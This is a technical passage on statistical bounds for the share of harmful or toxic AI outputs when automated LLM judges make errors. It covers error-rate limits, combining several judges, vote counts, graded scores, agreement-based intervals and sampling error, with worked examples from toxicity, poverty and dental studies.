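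The choice affected the possible conclusions about how deadly the virus was. With data up to April 24, Manski and Molinari's assumptions imply that at least 0.10% of infected Italians had died, which Stoye describes as close to the "flu-like" figures circulating at the time. His own assumptions raise that minimum to 0.26%.

Manski and Molinari concluded that at most 8.6% of infected Italians had died by April 6, well below the 12.5% among confirmed cases. The lower figure depends on assuming that at least a tenth of negative test results were wrong. Without that assumption, the confirmed cases could have been the only infections, and 12.5% of infected people could have died.

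A later paper, *Estimating population infection rates from non-random testing data*, says that Manski and Molinari's approach makes only a weak monotonicity assumption but produces wide bounds. It doesn't mention how much the range allowed for wrong negative results contributes to those bounds. Of Italy's 51% upper bound, 18.4 percentage points come from positive tests and about 33 from negative tests that the range allows to be wrong.

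### Three kinds of limit on the same data

The poverty study by Nicoletti and colleagues compares limits on total error, on α and β, and on φ and ω, all based on estimates from the Norwegian validation study. The table shows these estimates, the limits and the resulting bounds on the poverty rate. All the bounds allow for missing incomes, and those based on the limits on α and β also assume that β is at least as large as α.

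| What the limit applies to | Norwegian estimate | Limit | Bounds for Denmark | Interval width in ten countries (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total error | 6.5% | 7.3% | 2.4% to 19.9% | 17.1 to 20.0 |
| α and β | 5.2% and 9.4% | 11.3% | 0 to 13.6% | 13.6 to 16.4 |
| φ and ω | 11.9% and 4.1% | 14.0% | 7.4% to 24.4% | 16.7 to 19.4 |
| All three | | | 7.4% to 13.6% | 5.5 to 10.1 |

Each kind of limit alone gives an interval at least 13.6 points wide, but together they reduce the width to 10.1 points or less. Limiting φ gives the highest floor in every country, and limiting β gives the lowest ceiling. The total-error limit does not narrow the interval further once the others are applied.

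The common limit of 14% is looser than it needs to be for ω, which was only 4.1% in Norway. Among Danes with complete incomes, 10.1% were poor by their own answers, and limiting both φ and ω to 14% puts the true share between 8.7% and 22.7%. Setting each limit separately, at two standard errors above its estimate, would limit ω to 4.9% and lower the upper end to 14.5%.

The limits can validly be combined by taking the overlap, because the earlier proof that overlaps of upper limits are sharp also applies to φ and ω. For a given flag rate, both rise with the numbers of false flags and misses, as the total error rate, α and β do. The assumption that β is at least as large as α isn't an upper limit, but applying it jointly with the others makes little difference here. Among Danes with complete incomes, it raises the floor from 8.7% to 8.8%.

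The published gain is still too large because the upper ends of the intervals appear to cap the true poverty rate at the reported rate. Using the cap that follows from β ≤ 11.3% widens the joint intervals from between 5.5 and 10.1 points to between about 7 and 12 points. It also lowers the share of the width due to missing incomes from 67% to 82% down to 51% to 70%.

The same problem affects the paper's check of how much the choice of limits matters. Raising the limit on φ and ω from 14% to 50%, and the other limits in proportion, widens the narrowest interval only from 5.5 to 9.2 points. The published upper end stays at the reported poverty rate plus an allowance for missing incomes. With the correct cap, the interval would widen from about 7 to 16 points.

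A more serious problem for the floors is that they depend on carrying φ over from Norway, and poverty was more common in the Norwegian sample than in any of the ten countries. If people in those countries misreported at the Norwegian α and β, φ would range from 19% in Portugal to 49% in Denmark, above the 14% limit in every country. In Denmark, the true poverty rate among people with complete incomes would be 5.7%, below the floor of 8.7%.

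If we instead carry over φ = 11.9% and ω = 4.1%, the Danish poverty rate would be 12.6% and β would have to be 29%, far above its limit of 11.3%. All three limits can hold in Denmark, but only if Danish answers were more accurate than the Norwegian ones in some respect, and we can't establish that from the Norwegian study alone. If we trust α and β to carry over but not φ and ω, we lose the 8.7% floor and most of the gain from combining the limits.

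## Several judges, repeated verdicts and graded scores

Many teams run several judges on the same outputs. If we can defend limits on each judge's error rates, each judge gives its own interval for θ, and θ must lie in all of them.

Suppose a second, stricter judge also reads the 100,000 outputs in the running example:

| Judge | Flag rate | ᾱ | β̄ | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 1% | 20% | 1.01% to 2.5% |
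| Second | 1.5% | 0.1% | 50% | 1.40% to 3.0% |
| Overlap | | | | 1.40% to 2.5% |

The second judge rarely flags benign outputs, so it gives the better floor. The first misses less, so it gives the better ceiling.

The overlap is valid even if the judges tend to make the same mistakes, because each interval contains θ if that judge's limits hold, whatever the other judge does. But every extra judge adds limits that might be wrong. The overlap uses the highest floor and the lowest ceiling, and these are most likely to come from a judge whose limits are too optimistic.

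### Using the verdicts jointly

The overlap depends only on how many outputs each judge flags. We also know which outputs they both flag, and this can narrow the interval further.

Suppose two judges each flag 2% of outputs, with false-positive rates of at most ᾱ = 1% and miss rates of at most β̄ = 20%. Each judge alone puts the harm rate between 1.01% and 2.5%, so combining the two ranges doesn't narrow them. Comparing which outputs they flag can give a tighter upper bound. Each judge misses at most 20% of harmful outputs, so at least 60% of harmful outputs are flagged by both. The harm rate is therefore at most the share of all outputs that both judges flag, divided by 0.6.

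| Both judges flag | They disagree on | Sharp bounds on the harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.01% to 2.5% |
| 1.2% | 1.6% | 1.01% to 2.0% |
| 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.02% to 1.67% |
| 0.8% | 2.4% | 1.22% to 1.33% |
| 0.7% | 2.6% | none |

The floor rises too. Each judge must correctly flag at least about 1% of all outputs. If only 0.8% of outputs are flagged by both judges, their correct flags can't all be on the same outputs, so more than 1% of outputs must be harmful. In the last row, the floor would be above the ceiling, so at least one of the four limits must be wrong.

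Chen and colleagues compute such bounds by extending the earlier linear program from one judge's verdicts to patterns of verdicts. Three judges can produce eight patterns, from three passes to three flags. For each pattern, the unknown is the share of all outputs that are harmful and receive that pattern, which can range from zero to the share of all outputs that receive it. These unknowns sum to θ.

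Each limit becomes a linear inequality. For example, if the first judge misses at most 20% of harmful outputs (β̄ = 20%), the patterns in which it flags must contain at least 80% of them. The sharp bounds are the smallest and largest θ that satisfy all the inequalities.

### Three judges and 1,000 responses

Chen and colleagues try this on the 1,000 chatbot responses behind the error rates quoted earlier for GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, all now several generations old. The data come from *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024). A security company supplied the responses. Three people and the three models labelled them. Chen and colleagues treat a separate set of reference labels as the truth, and by those labels 65% of the responses are toxic.

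They use each model's actual error rates on the 1,000 responses as its limits. The table gives their intervals for the models and adds intervals for the three people, which follow from the same formula:

| Judge | Flag rate | α | β | Interval for the toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 12.9% | 20.5% | 49.7% to 70.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 15.1% | 33.8% | 39.1% to 73.0% |
| Claude-2 | 27.2% | 13.7% | 65.5% | 15.6% to 78.9% |
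| Person 1 | 53.6% | 7.1% | 21.4% | 50.1% to 68.2% |
| Person 2 | 62.7% | 20.0% | 14.3% | 53.4% to 73.2% |
| Person 3 | 60.1% | 13.4% | 14.8% | 53.9% to 70.5% |

For the three models, the overlap is 49.7% to 70.7%, which is GPT-4's own interval because it lies inside the other two. Combining intervals helps more for the three people, whose overlap is 53.9% to 68.2%, because the third person's interval gives the lower bound and the first person's gives the upper bound.

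Every interval had to contain 65%, because the limits were the true error rates on the same responses. The study shows how wide the intervals are, but it doesn't test whether limits set in advance would have held. Allowing for sampling error in the models' error rates widens the overlap of the intervals to 46.8%–74.4%.

Chen and colleagues also ran the linear program on the models' eight verdict patterns and again got 49.7% to 70.7%. The upper end, 707 toxic responses out of 1,000, is still possible if all 652 responses that at least one model flagged are toxic, along with 55 that no model flagged. GPT-4 would then miss 20.5% of toxic responses, which is exactly its limit. GPT-4 Turbo would miss 32% and Claude-2 62%, both within their limits, and no model would have any false positives.

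A similar scenario is possible at the lower end. Suppose the toxic responses are the 562 that GPT-4 flagged, except for 65 that no other model flagged. GPT-4 then reaches its false positive limit, while the other models stay within theirs. The other models' limits are too loose, and their flags overlap too much with GPT-4's, to rule out either scenario.

### What a vote count loses

If a team stores only the number of flags each response received, it can't tell which models raised them. Chen and colleagues use the counts to calculate the average flag rate of the three models, which is 43.9%. The average false positive and false negative rates are 13.9% and 39.9%. Putting these averages into the usual formula gives a range of 34.8% to 73.1%, nearly twice as wide as before.

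Averaging loses so much because the models differ greatly. GPT-4 alone gives a useful interval, but the average mixes its verdicts with those of Claude-2, which misses two thirds of toxic responses. The count also treats very different pairs of flags as the same two votes. For 25% of responses, the only flags came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, while for 1% they came from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2.

However, much of the loss in this comparison comes from using only the average count. The counts themselves say more:

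| Votes | All responses | Toxic responses | Benign responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.8% | 14.2% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 17.2% | 17.7% | 16.3% |
| 2 | 29.5% | 42.0% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 18.5% | 26.2% | 4.3% |

We can treat "at least one vote" as a judge. It flags 65.2% of responses, with a false positive rate of 26.9% and a false negative rate of 14.2%, which puts the toxic share between 52.4% and 76.0%. Treating "at least two votes" the same way gives 41.8% to 70.4%. The overlap, 52.4% to 70.4%, is slightly narrower than the interval from the named models, even though it uses only vote counts.

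This requires error limits for each number of votes, which is a different assumption from having limits for each model. The same labelled responses can supply both. A team can choose between them later only if it stores every model's verdict, because it can't reliably recover GPT-4's verdicts from the counts.

### Graded scores

Some judges give a score instead of a verdict, for example from 0 for harmless to 1 for clearly harmful. When an output gets repeated verdicts, the share that flag it is also a score.

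Suppose we can defend limits on the average scores: harmful outputs average at least A, and benign outputs average at most B. Let s be the average score over all outputs. The same argument as for flag rates then gives

(s − B)/(1 − B) ≤ θ ≤ s/A,

cut off at 0 and 1. These bounds are sharp if s is all we know. If we know how many outputs received each score, Chen and colleagues show that we can often do better by sorting.

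Their simulation has a judge that reads each output five times, and 65% of outputs are truly positive (harmful, in our terms). The score is the share of the five verdicts that are flags. For every 1,000 outputs, the counts are:

| Flags out of five | Score | Outputs | Running total of outputs | Running total of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 207 | 207 | 207 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 208 | 415 | 373 |
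| 3 | 0.6 | 178 | 593 | 480 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 152 | 745 | 541 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 137 | 882 | 568 |
| 0 | 0 | 118 | 1,000 | 568 |

The average score is 0.568. With A = 0.7 and B = 0.3, the average alone gives 38.3% to 81.2%.

A harm rate of 81.2% is impossible. If 812 of the 1,000 outputs were harmful, their scores would have to average at least 0.7, for a total of at least 568. All 1,000 outputs together total 568, but 882 of them have scores above zero, so any 812 outputs must total less than that.

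For any candidate harm rate, the harmful outputs have the highest possible total score when they are at the top of the sorted list. The rate is possible if and only if this total is high enough to meet the limit A and leaves a low enough total for the benign outputs to meet the limit B.

The top 784 outputs have a total of 549, just enough for an average of 0.7, so the ceiling is 78.4%. The same method raises the floor to 47.9%. The new interval, 47.9% to 78.4%, is 29% narrower than the one from the average alone.

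The gain from sorting depends on the limits. With A = 0.6 and B = 0.4, sorting raises the floor only from 28.0% to 31.7% and leaves the ceiling at 94.7%. Sorting never helps with yes-or-no verdicts, because the flag rate already determines how many outputs have each score.

Sorting also helps with the vote counts in the toxicity study, where each response's score is the share of the three models that flagged it. With the same two averaged error rates, sorting narrows the interval from 34.8%–73.1% to 45.2%–73.1%. So about 60% of the extra width that Chen and colleagues attribute to counting comes from reducing the counts to their average.

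When several judges each answer several versions of a question, Chen and colleagues recommend storing every judge's answer to every version. Suppose two reliable judges each flag an output on three of five versions. They might have flagged it on the same three versions, or overlapped on only one. The total is six flags in both cases, but the first may be much better evidence of harm.

### If the judges erred independently

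Three judges would be enough to determine θ exactly if their errors were independent among harmful outputs and among benign ones, so that within each group, knowing one judge's mistakes would not help predict another's. Statisticians have used this idea since Dawid and Skene (1979). In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) set out a version for judges that decide whether AI agents completed their tasks.

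Write J for 1 − α − β, with a subscript for each judge, and c₁₂ for the covariance of the first two judges' verdicts. The covariance is the share of outputs that both flag, minus the product of their flag rates. Under independence,

c₁₂ = θ(1 − θ)J₁J₂,

and likewise for the other pairs. For all three verdicts there is a similar quantity, the third central moment:

T = θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ)J₁J₂J₃.

These are four equations in four unknowns. Dividing T² by the product of the three covariances removes the J terms:

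T²/(c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = (1 − 2θ)²/(θ(1 − θ)).

If every judge is better than chance, the sign of T shows whether θ is above or below one half.

The three models' verdicts in the toxicity data have covariances of 0.164, 0.067 and 0.064, and T is −0.0015. The formula gives a toxic share of 51.4%, but the actual share is 65%. It also implies that GPT-4 misses about 3% of toxic responses, but the actual figure is 20.5%.

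The formula fails because the models often make mistakes on the same responses. If their errors were independent, all three would miss 4.5% of toxic responses and wrongly flag 0.3% of benign ones. In fact, all three missed 14.2% and wrongly flagged 4.3%. When all three pass a toxic response, the formula counts their agreement as evidence that the response is benign.

Newer models share mistakes too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. On 400 general test pairs, each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their average accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

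*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studies models that judge how sentences relate to each other. It finds that nine judges from seven model families provide about as much information as two independent ones. The panel did no better than its best member, much as the overlap for the three toxicity models was no narrower than GPT-4's interval.

Asking one judge repeatedly is worse still. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) collected 52,500 verdicts from seven small and medium-sized models, ten per item. On the half of their benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. A standard model that assumes independence underestimated the sum of the two error rates in all 42 settings they tried.

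Zhang and Martinez propose a model with an extra parameter for the correlation between repeated verdicts. On the balanced half, its 95% intervals for prevalence contained the true value about 90% of the time. The model generally needs at least five verdicts per item and still assumes a particular form for the correlation.

Ameur and colleagues allow the covariances and T to differ from their values under independence by up to a stated amount. In a simulated example with a true success rate of 52.5%, assuming independence gives an estimate of 50.2%. Allowing the full dependence in the simulation gives a range of 41.3% to 59.7%, and allowing half of it gives 45.7% to 54.7%. The verdicts can't show how much dependence to allow, so this limit also needs outside evidence.

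The bounds from each judge's own error limits hold however dependent the judges' errors are, but a second judge adds less when it shares the first one's mistakes, because the two then disagree less. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of small open models, so a weaker judge of a different kind may be more useful than a second strong one.

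### An interval from agreement

Independence is also behind the kappa interval of Kunz and colleagues, which we applied earlier to people rereading flags. It needs only two readers and no outside limits on their errors. The exact definition of Cohen's kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the readers would agree if each gave the same number of positive verdicts but assigned them at random.

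Suppose both readers have the same α and β and err independently. Their flag rate p is then the same, and kappa works out as

κ = θ(1 − θ)(1 − α − β)²/(p(1 − p)).

This and the equation for the flag rate are two equations in three unknowns, so they leave a range of possible harm rates. The odds of harm are lowest when β = 0, at κ times the odds of a flag, and highest when α = 0, at the odds of a flag divided by κ.

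Kunz and colleagues apply this to tooth decay among children in Flanders, Belgium. Sixteen dentists examined thousands of children, and a separate examiner also saw 120 to 157 children in each of three years. The agreement between the dentists and this examiner gives kappa:

| Age | Observed decay | κ | Interval for true decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11.8% | 0.577 | 7.2% to 18.8% |
| 8 | 28.0% | 0.602 | 19.0% to 39.3% |
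| 10 | 38.0% | 0.746 | 31.4% to 45.1% |

An earlier analysis had treated the separate examiner as always right and corrected the observed rates accordingly, to 9.4%, 24.7% and 30.6%. The last of these falls just outside the new interval. (Kunz and colleagues write that it is the figure for age 6 that falls outside, but their own numbers put it inside.)

Kunz and colleagues note that kappa depends on how common the disease is, so a value from one group of children may not hold in another. In their example, decay was more common among the children whom two examiners saw, and those children may also have been harder to assess.

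The independence assumption is a more serious problem for AI judges. In the toxicity data, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo have a kappa of 0.65. With the average of their flag rates, the method bounds the prevalence between 41.6% and 62.7%, which excludes the true value of 65%. The two models have different error rates and share mistakes, so the assumptions of equal error rates and independent errors both fail.

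Using repeated verdicts from one judge as the two readings would be especially misleading. A judge that always repeats its verdict has a kappa of 1, so the interval shrinks to a single point, the flag rate, however many mistakes the judge makes.

### What verdicts can refute

If two judges disagree on a share d of outputs, their total error rates must add up to at least d, because exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. At least one judge must therefore be wrong on d/2 or more of the outputs. Disagreement between judges can thus show that at least one of their assumed error limits is too low, which a single judge's flag rate can never do.

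The toxicity data show how much this reveals:

| Judges | Disagree on | At least one errs on | Actual total error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude-2 | 39.4% | 19.7% | 17.8% and 47.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 | 36.5% | 18.3% | 27.3% and 47.4% |
| GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo | 17.5% | 8.8% | 17.8% and 27.3% |

GPT-4 and Claude-2 disagree so often that we can reject, without any labels, the claim that each is wrong on at most 15% of responses. But disagreement doesn't reveal cases where both judges are wrong. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo disagreed on 17.5% of responses, so their error rates must add up to at least 17.5%. They were also both wrong on 13.8% of responses, which count toward both error rates, so the actual total was 45.1%.

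This test is weak when harm is rare. Two judges that flag 2% and 1% of outputs can disagree on at most 3%, so their disagreement can never refute a total-error limit of 1.5% for each. Separate limits on false positives and false negatives are easier to refute. In the last row of the earlier table of two judges, for example, disagreement on 2.6% of outputs ruled them out.

Vote patterns can also show that judges behave differently on new data. Chen and colleagues have only vote counts for the 28,194 responses in Cheng and colleagues' training set. Using the averaged error rates from the 1,000 labelled responses, they find that at least 55.4% of the training set is toxic. Sorting by votes raises this lower bound to about 63%, but the upper bound is 100% either way.

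The three models unanimously flagged 44.4% of the training responses. On the labelled set, they unanimously flagged 26.2% of toxic responses and 4.3% of benign ones. At those rates, they would have unanimously flagged at most 26.2% of the training set, even if every response in it were toxic. So either the models were more prone to flag the training responses together, or the labelled responses weren't typical. The upper limits on error could still hold, since the models might have been more accurate on the training set, but the labelled responses are poor evidence that they do.

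Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, uses this kind of reasoning to build an alarm for inaccurate judges. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and the alarm goes off if no possible set of correct answers would put every judge at or above that minimum. The calculation allows for any correlation between the judges' errors.

His example uses 25 comparisons of chatbot answers from the MT-Bench benchmark. GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's creators each judged whether answer A or answer B was better, or whether the two were tied. The panel chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times, while GPT-4 chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times.

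Corrada-Emmanuel checks all 351 ways in which the 25 right answers could be divided among A, B and ties. If all 25 were A, for example, the panel could be right on at most 5, or 20%. In a longer account, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025), he reports that no division lets both judges be right more than 46% of the time on all three kinds of answer, so an alarm set at 50% would go off.

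The alarm was correct when checked against the majority verdicts of human experts. GPT-4 recognised only one of seven ties, and the panel recognised only one of the four cases in which A was better. The alarm doesn't show which judge is at fault, and it depends on the assumption that right answers exist. Human experts agree on only about 80% of MT-Bench comparisons. If each comparison has one right answer, two experts who disagree on 20% of them can't both be right on more than 90%.

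Judges that agree can never set off such an alarm, even if they are all wrong. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) measured how often this problem arises when models answer financial questions under varied conditions. For 60% of the wrong answers, the model's consistency score was at least 0.8 out of 1, and in more than three quarters of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer every time. To find such mistakes, a team needs labels from a source other than the judges.

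## Setting the limits from labelled samples and allowing for sampling error

So far we have mostly treated the flag rate p as exact and the limits on the judge's errors as given. In practice we estimate p from a sample of outputs, and the limits from a smaller sample that people have labelled. Both estimates have sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow. But collecting more verdicts from the same judge doesn't make us less uncertain about its error rates, because we can't tell from the verdicts alone which of them are wrong.

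The Flemish dental survey analysed by Kunz and colleagues is subject to both sampling error and dentists' mistakes. Dentists found decay in 11.8% of 3,378 six-year-olds, and the usual 95% confidence interval for that figure is 10.6% to 13.0%. That interval allows only for sampling error. Allowing only for the dentists' mistakes gives bounds of 7.2% and 18.8%, and allowing for both gives an interval of 5.7% to 21.9%. Examining more children would narrow this last interval, but no further than the bounds that allow only for mistakes.

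### What verdicts alone can't do

Suppose a method computes a confidence interval from verdicts alone, and the interval contains the harm rate θ at least 95% of the time, whatever the judge is like. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that this interval must be the whole range from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time.

The proof uses the random judge from earlier, whose verdicts have the same distribution whether none of the outputs are harmful or all of them are. The method's interval must therefore include 0% in at least 95% of samples and 100% in at least 95% of samples, so it includes both in at least 90%. This holds for any number of outputs. A method that reports a short interval from flags alone must either assume there are no such judges or have less than 95% coverage for some of them.

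### From labelled outputs to an interval

Labelled outputs let us overcome the theorem's limitation, provided that the judge errs on them about as often as it does on the traffic. In the running example, the judge flagged 2,000 of 100,000 outputs. Suppose people have also labelled 1,000 other outputs, of which 200 were harmful and 800 were benign. The judge missed 30 of the harmful outputs and flagged 4 of the benign ones. We want a 95% confidence interval for θ.

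1. Divide up the 5% risk of error. We need four limits: a lower and an upper limit on p, an upper limit on the false positive rate α, and an upper limit on the false negative rate β. Give each a 1.25% risk of being wrong. The risk that at least one is wrong is then at most 5%, even if the four errors are related.
2. Find the limits on p. The exact binomial method, due to Clopper and Pearson, takes as the lower limit the flag rate at which 2,000 or more flags would have a 1.25% chance. The upper limit is the rate at which 2,000 or fewer would have that chance. This gives 1.90% to 2.10%.
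3. Find ᾱ, the rate at which 4 or fewer false flags among 800 benign outputs would have a 1.25% chance. It is 1.40%.
4. Find β̄ in the same way from 30 misses among 200 harmful outputs. It is 21.6%.
5. Put the least favourable values into the formulas for separate limits. The lower end is (0.0190 − 0.0140)/(1 − 0.0140), or 0.51%. The upper end is 0.0210/(1 − 0.216), or 2.68%.

If we had used the observed rates as the limits, with no allowance for sampling error, we would have got 1.51% to 2.35%. To see where the extra width comes from, we can allow for sampling error in one count at a time:

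| Sampling error allowed for | Interval for θ | Width (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.51% to 2.35% | 0.85 |
| 2,000 flags in 100,000 | 1.41% to 2.47% | 1.06 |
| 30 misses in 200 | 1.51% to 2.55% | 1.04 |
| 4 false flags in 800 | 0.61% to 2.35% | 1.75 |
| All three | 0.51% to 2.68% | 2.17 |

The 4 false flags in the labelled sample account for about two thirds of the extra width. With so few, the limit on the false-flag rate is nearly three times the observed rate, and we then subtract that limit from a flag rate that is only slightly higher. These false flags don't affect the ceiling, where the 30 misses matter most.

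Judging a hundred times as many outputs would barely narrow the interval. With 200,000 flags in 10 million outputs, it would still be about 0.6% to 2.6%. Ten times as many labels, with the same error rates, would give 1.2% to 2.5%.

Because we have used only upper limits, the interval would still run from 1.51% to 2.35% even with unlimited labels and verdicts. The same labels also provide lower limits on α and β. If we use those too, splitting the 5% risk six ways and applying the formula for ranges, the interval is 0.47% to 2.58%. At this sample size that is hardly different from the interval we get from upper limits alone, but with unlimited labels and verdicts it would shrink to a single value, 1.78%. The upper limits, however, still hold if the judge does better on the traffic than on the labelled outputs, while the lower limits may not.

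We don't have to split the risk equally. If we gave 2.25% to the false flags and only 0.25% to the lower limit on p, the lower end would rise from 0.51% to 0.59%. But we would have to choose the split before seeing the counts. If there were several judges, we would have to choose among them beforehand too, since picking whichever gives the narrowest interval favours judges that made fewer errors on the labelled sample by chance.

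The binomial method also assumes that outputs are independent. If many come from the same conversation or user, the sampling error is larger than the method calculates. But if we only want the harm rate among these 100,000 outputs, p has no sampling error.

### Finding harmful outputs to label

The 200 harmful outputs are the hardest part of the labelled sample to get. If 1.78% of traffic is harmful, people would have to read about 11,000 random outputs to find 200. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 18 harmful ones. If the judge missed 3 of those, β could be as high as 38% at 95% confidence.

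If the harmful examples come from the judge's own flags, the sample contains no misses, so β appears to be zero. Selecting them with a different judge causes a subtler problem, because the sample leaves out any harm that judge missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had people label only outputs that an automated judge called StrongREJECT had flagged, because reading the rest would have used up the labelling budget. By the paper's counts, 5,205 of the 6,642 labelled outputs were harmless (the percentages printed beside the counts appear to be swapped). These labels provide a lot of evidence about false flags, but they can't be used to estimate how much harm StrongREJECT missed.

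The paper then corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. This removes the outputs the judge wrongly flagged but doesn't add back the harmful ones it missed, so when the rate is a share of outputs, the result is only a lower bound on the true rate.

### Auditing the passes

People can set a limit on the missed-harm share ω by reading a random sample of passes, without searching for harmful examples. Suppose they read 300 passes and find no harm. If 1% of passes were harmful, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So we can say with 95% confidence that ω is below about 1%. In general, the 95% limit after n passes with no harm is about 3/n.

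For the 100,000 outputs in the example, this puts θ at no more than 2.97%. That isn't much worse than the 2.68% we got from 1,000 labels, and because the audit uses outputs from the traffic itself, we don't have to assume that error rates measured elsewhere apply here.

If the judge misses 15% of harmful outputs and θ is 1.78%, about 0.27% of passes are harmful, and a sample of 300 passes would contain no harmful outputs only 44% of the time. Finding one harmful pass raises the limit on ω to 1.6%. A team that gets an unwelcome result can't validly draw another 300 and report only the second audit.

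When flags are rare, a small audit gives only a loose ceiling. At p = 0.1%, 300 clean passes put the ceiling at 1.1%, and getting ω̄ down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean passes. In the GitHub toxicity study, 4 of 4,800 randomly chosen passes were toxic, which limits ω to 0.19% among the conversations that reviewers hadn't already singled out. When the flags and misses that reviewers had found elsewhere are included, at most about 0.95% of all conversations were toxic, compared with an estimate of 0.82%.

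### Covering the interval or the true value

A 95% confidence interval for bounds can be designed to contain the whole identified interval in 95% of samples, or to contain the true θ in 95% of samples, wherever θ lies between the bounds. Imbens and Manski (2004) drew this distinction, and Stoye (2009) developed it further.

The second kind of interval is shorter. If the bounds are far apart, θ can't be near both of them, so an error at the far end won't make the interval miss θ. We can then allow a 5% risk at each end instead of 2.5%. With normally distributed estimates, this means extending the interval 1.64 standard errors beyond each bound instead of 1.96. Kunz and colleagues' dental intervals are of this kind.

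In the running example, allowing a 5% risk at each end gives an interval of 0.65% to 2.63%, compared with 0.51% to 2.68%. This shortcut requires sampling error to be small relative to the distance between the bounds. Sampling error moved the lower end by one percentage point, and the bounds were only 0.85 points apart, so 0.51% to 2.68% is the safer interval to report. A developer who only wants to claim an upper limit can put the whole 5% risk on that end and report 2.63% without having to meet this condition.

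### The cost in the toxicity data

For the 1,000 chatbot responses in the toxicity study, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer allowed for sampling error by replacing six error rates, two for each model, with exact one-sided limits. Each limit had a risk of 0.05/6. This widened the bounds from 49.7%–70.7% to 46.8%–74.4%. Only GPT-4's limits affected the result. Its ᾱ rose from 12.9% to 17.7% and its β̄ from 20.5% to 24.5%.

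The three economists call this widening modest. But their calculation leaves out sampling error in the flag rates, as they acknowledge, which matters if the 1,000 responses represent a larger stream. If we use GPT-4 alone and give each of its four limits a 1.25% risk of being wrong, we get an interval of about 43% to 79%. It is 36 points wide, compared with 28 in their version and 21 with no allowance for sampling error.

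They suggest a general formula for the missing part, which puts a band of equal width around the frequency of every verdict pattern. The formula is a poor choice for rare flags because the band is much wider than it needs to be. For 100,000 outputs and a single judge, the band extends 0.47 percentage points on either side of p, while the exact binomial limits are only 0.10 points away when p is 2%.

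### Single estimates instead of bounds

Someone who believes the labelled error rates apply to the traffic can estimate θ directly. Lee and colleagues put the observed rates into the Rogan-Gladen formula and add a confidence interval that allows for sampling error in all three counts. For the running example, the estimate is 1.78%, with an interval of 0.99% to 2.30%. False flags contribute 95% of the variance.

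This interval is much narrower than 0.51% to 2.68%, partly because it doesn't assume that sampling error was at its worst in every count at once. In tests on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, such intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the labelled examples there were a random tenth of the same data, so the judge's error rates on them should be close to its error rates on the rest.

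Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing a labelling budget between benign and harmful outputs. For our example, the rule gives about ten benign outputs for each harmful one, which minimises the length of the interval. A developer who needs a low upper bound should instead label a larger share of harmful outputs, because benign labels don't affect our upper bound.

Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference, which corrects p by subtracting the average of "verdict minus truth", has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction. With 1,000 labels on random traffic and the error rates in our example, its standard error would be about 0.28 percentage points, compared with 0.32 for the Rogan-Gladen correction and 0.42 for human labels without a judge.

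The labels for prediction-powered inference must come from a random sample of the traffic. Our labelled set was 20% harmful, so it contains far more misses than a random sample would. The judge made 4 false flags and 30 misses among the 1,000 labelled outputs, and adjusting for these would wrongly raise the estimate from the 2% flag rate to 4.6%. The Rogan-Gladen correction avoids this problem because it needs only α and β to stay the same, and Lee and colleagues show that it remains accurate when the mix of harmful and harmless outputs changes.

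*SARSteer* uses its human check in a similar way. Its judge's flag rate was 8 points too high, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 11 points. The paper calls the error "strictly one-sided" and treats its reported attack success rates as upper bounds. The error isn't strictly one-sided, because the judge had three misses, though false flags clearly outnumber misses overall. The 500 responses came from five models with and without a defence, so the flag rate could still be too low for one of those combinations.

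*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* uses a method between bounds and single estimates, finding the most likely harm rate with α and β restricted to ranges. Each range is a 75% credible interval, so it has a 75% probability of containing the true value of α or β, given the labels and a flat prior.

For our labelled counts, those ranges would be about 0.33% to 0.95% for α and 12.5% to 18.3% for β. The formula for ranges would then put θ between 1.2% and 2.1%. We shouldn't read that as a 95% interval, since the probability that both ranges are right is only about 56%. The method deliberately uses narrow ranges because they make the estimate vary less from sample to sample, although they introduce some bias when the true rates fall outside them. On real data, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when the method also grouped the outputs by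 the judge's confidence.

That trade makes sense for someone who wants the best guess from few labels, but not for a worst-case claim. The paper also considers the simpler case of fixing α and β at slightly wrong values, and shows that the bias doesn't vanish as the samples grow. At a harm rate of 2%, a one-point error in α causes 49 times as much bias as the same error in β.

### How often current judges err

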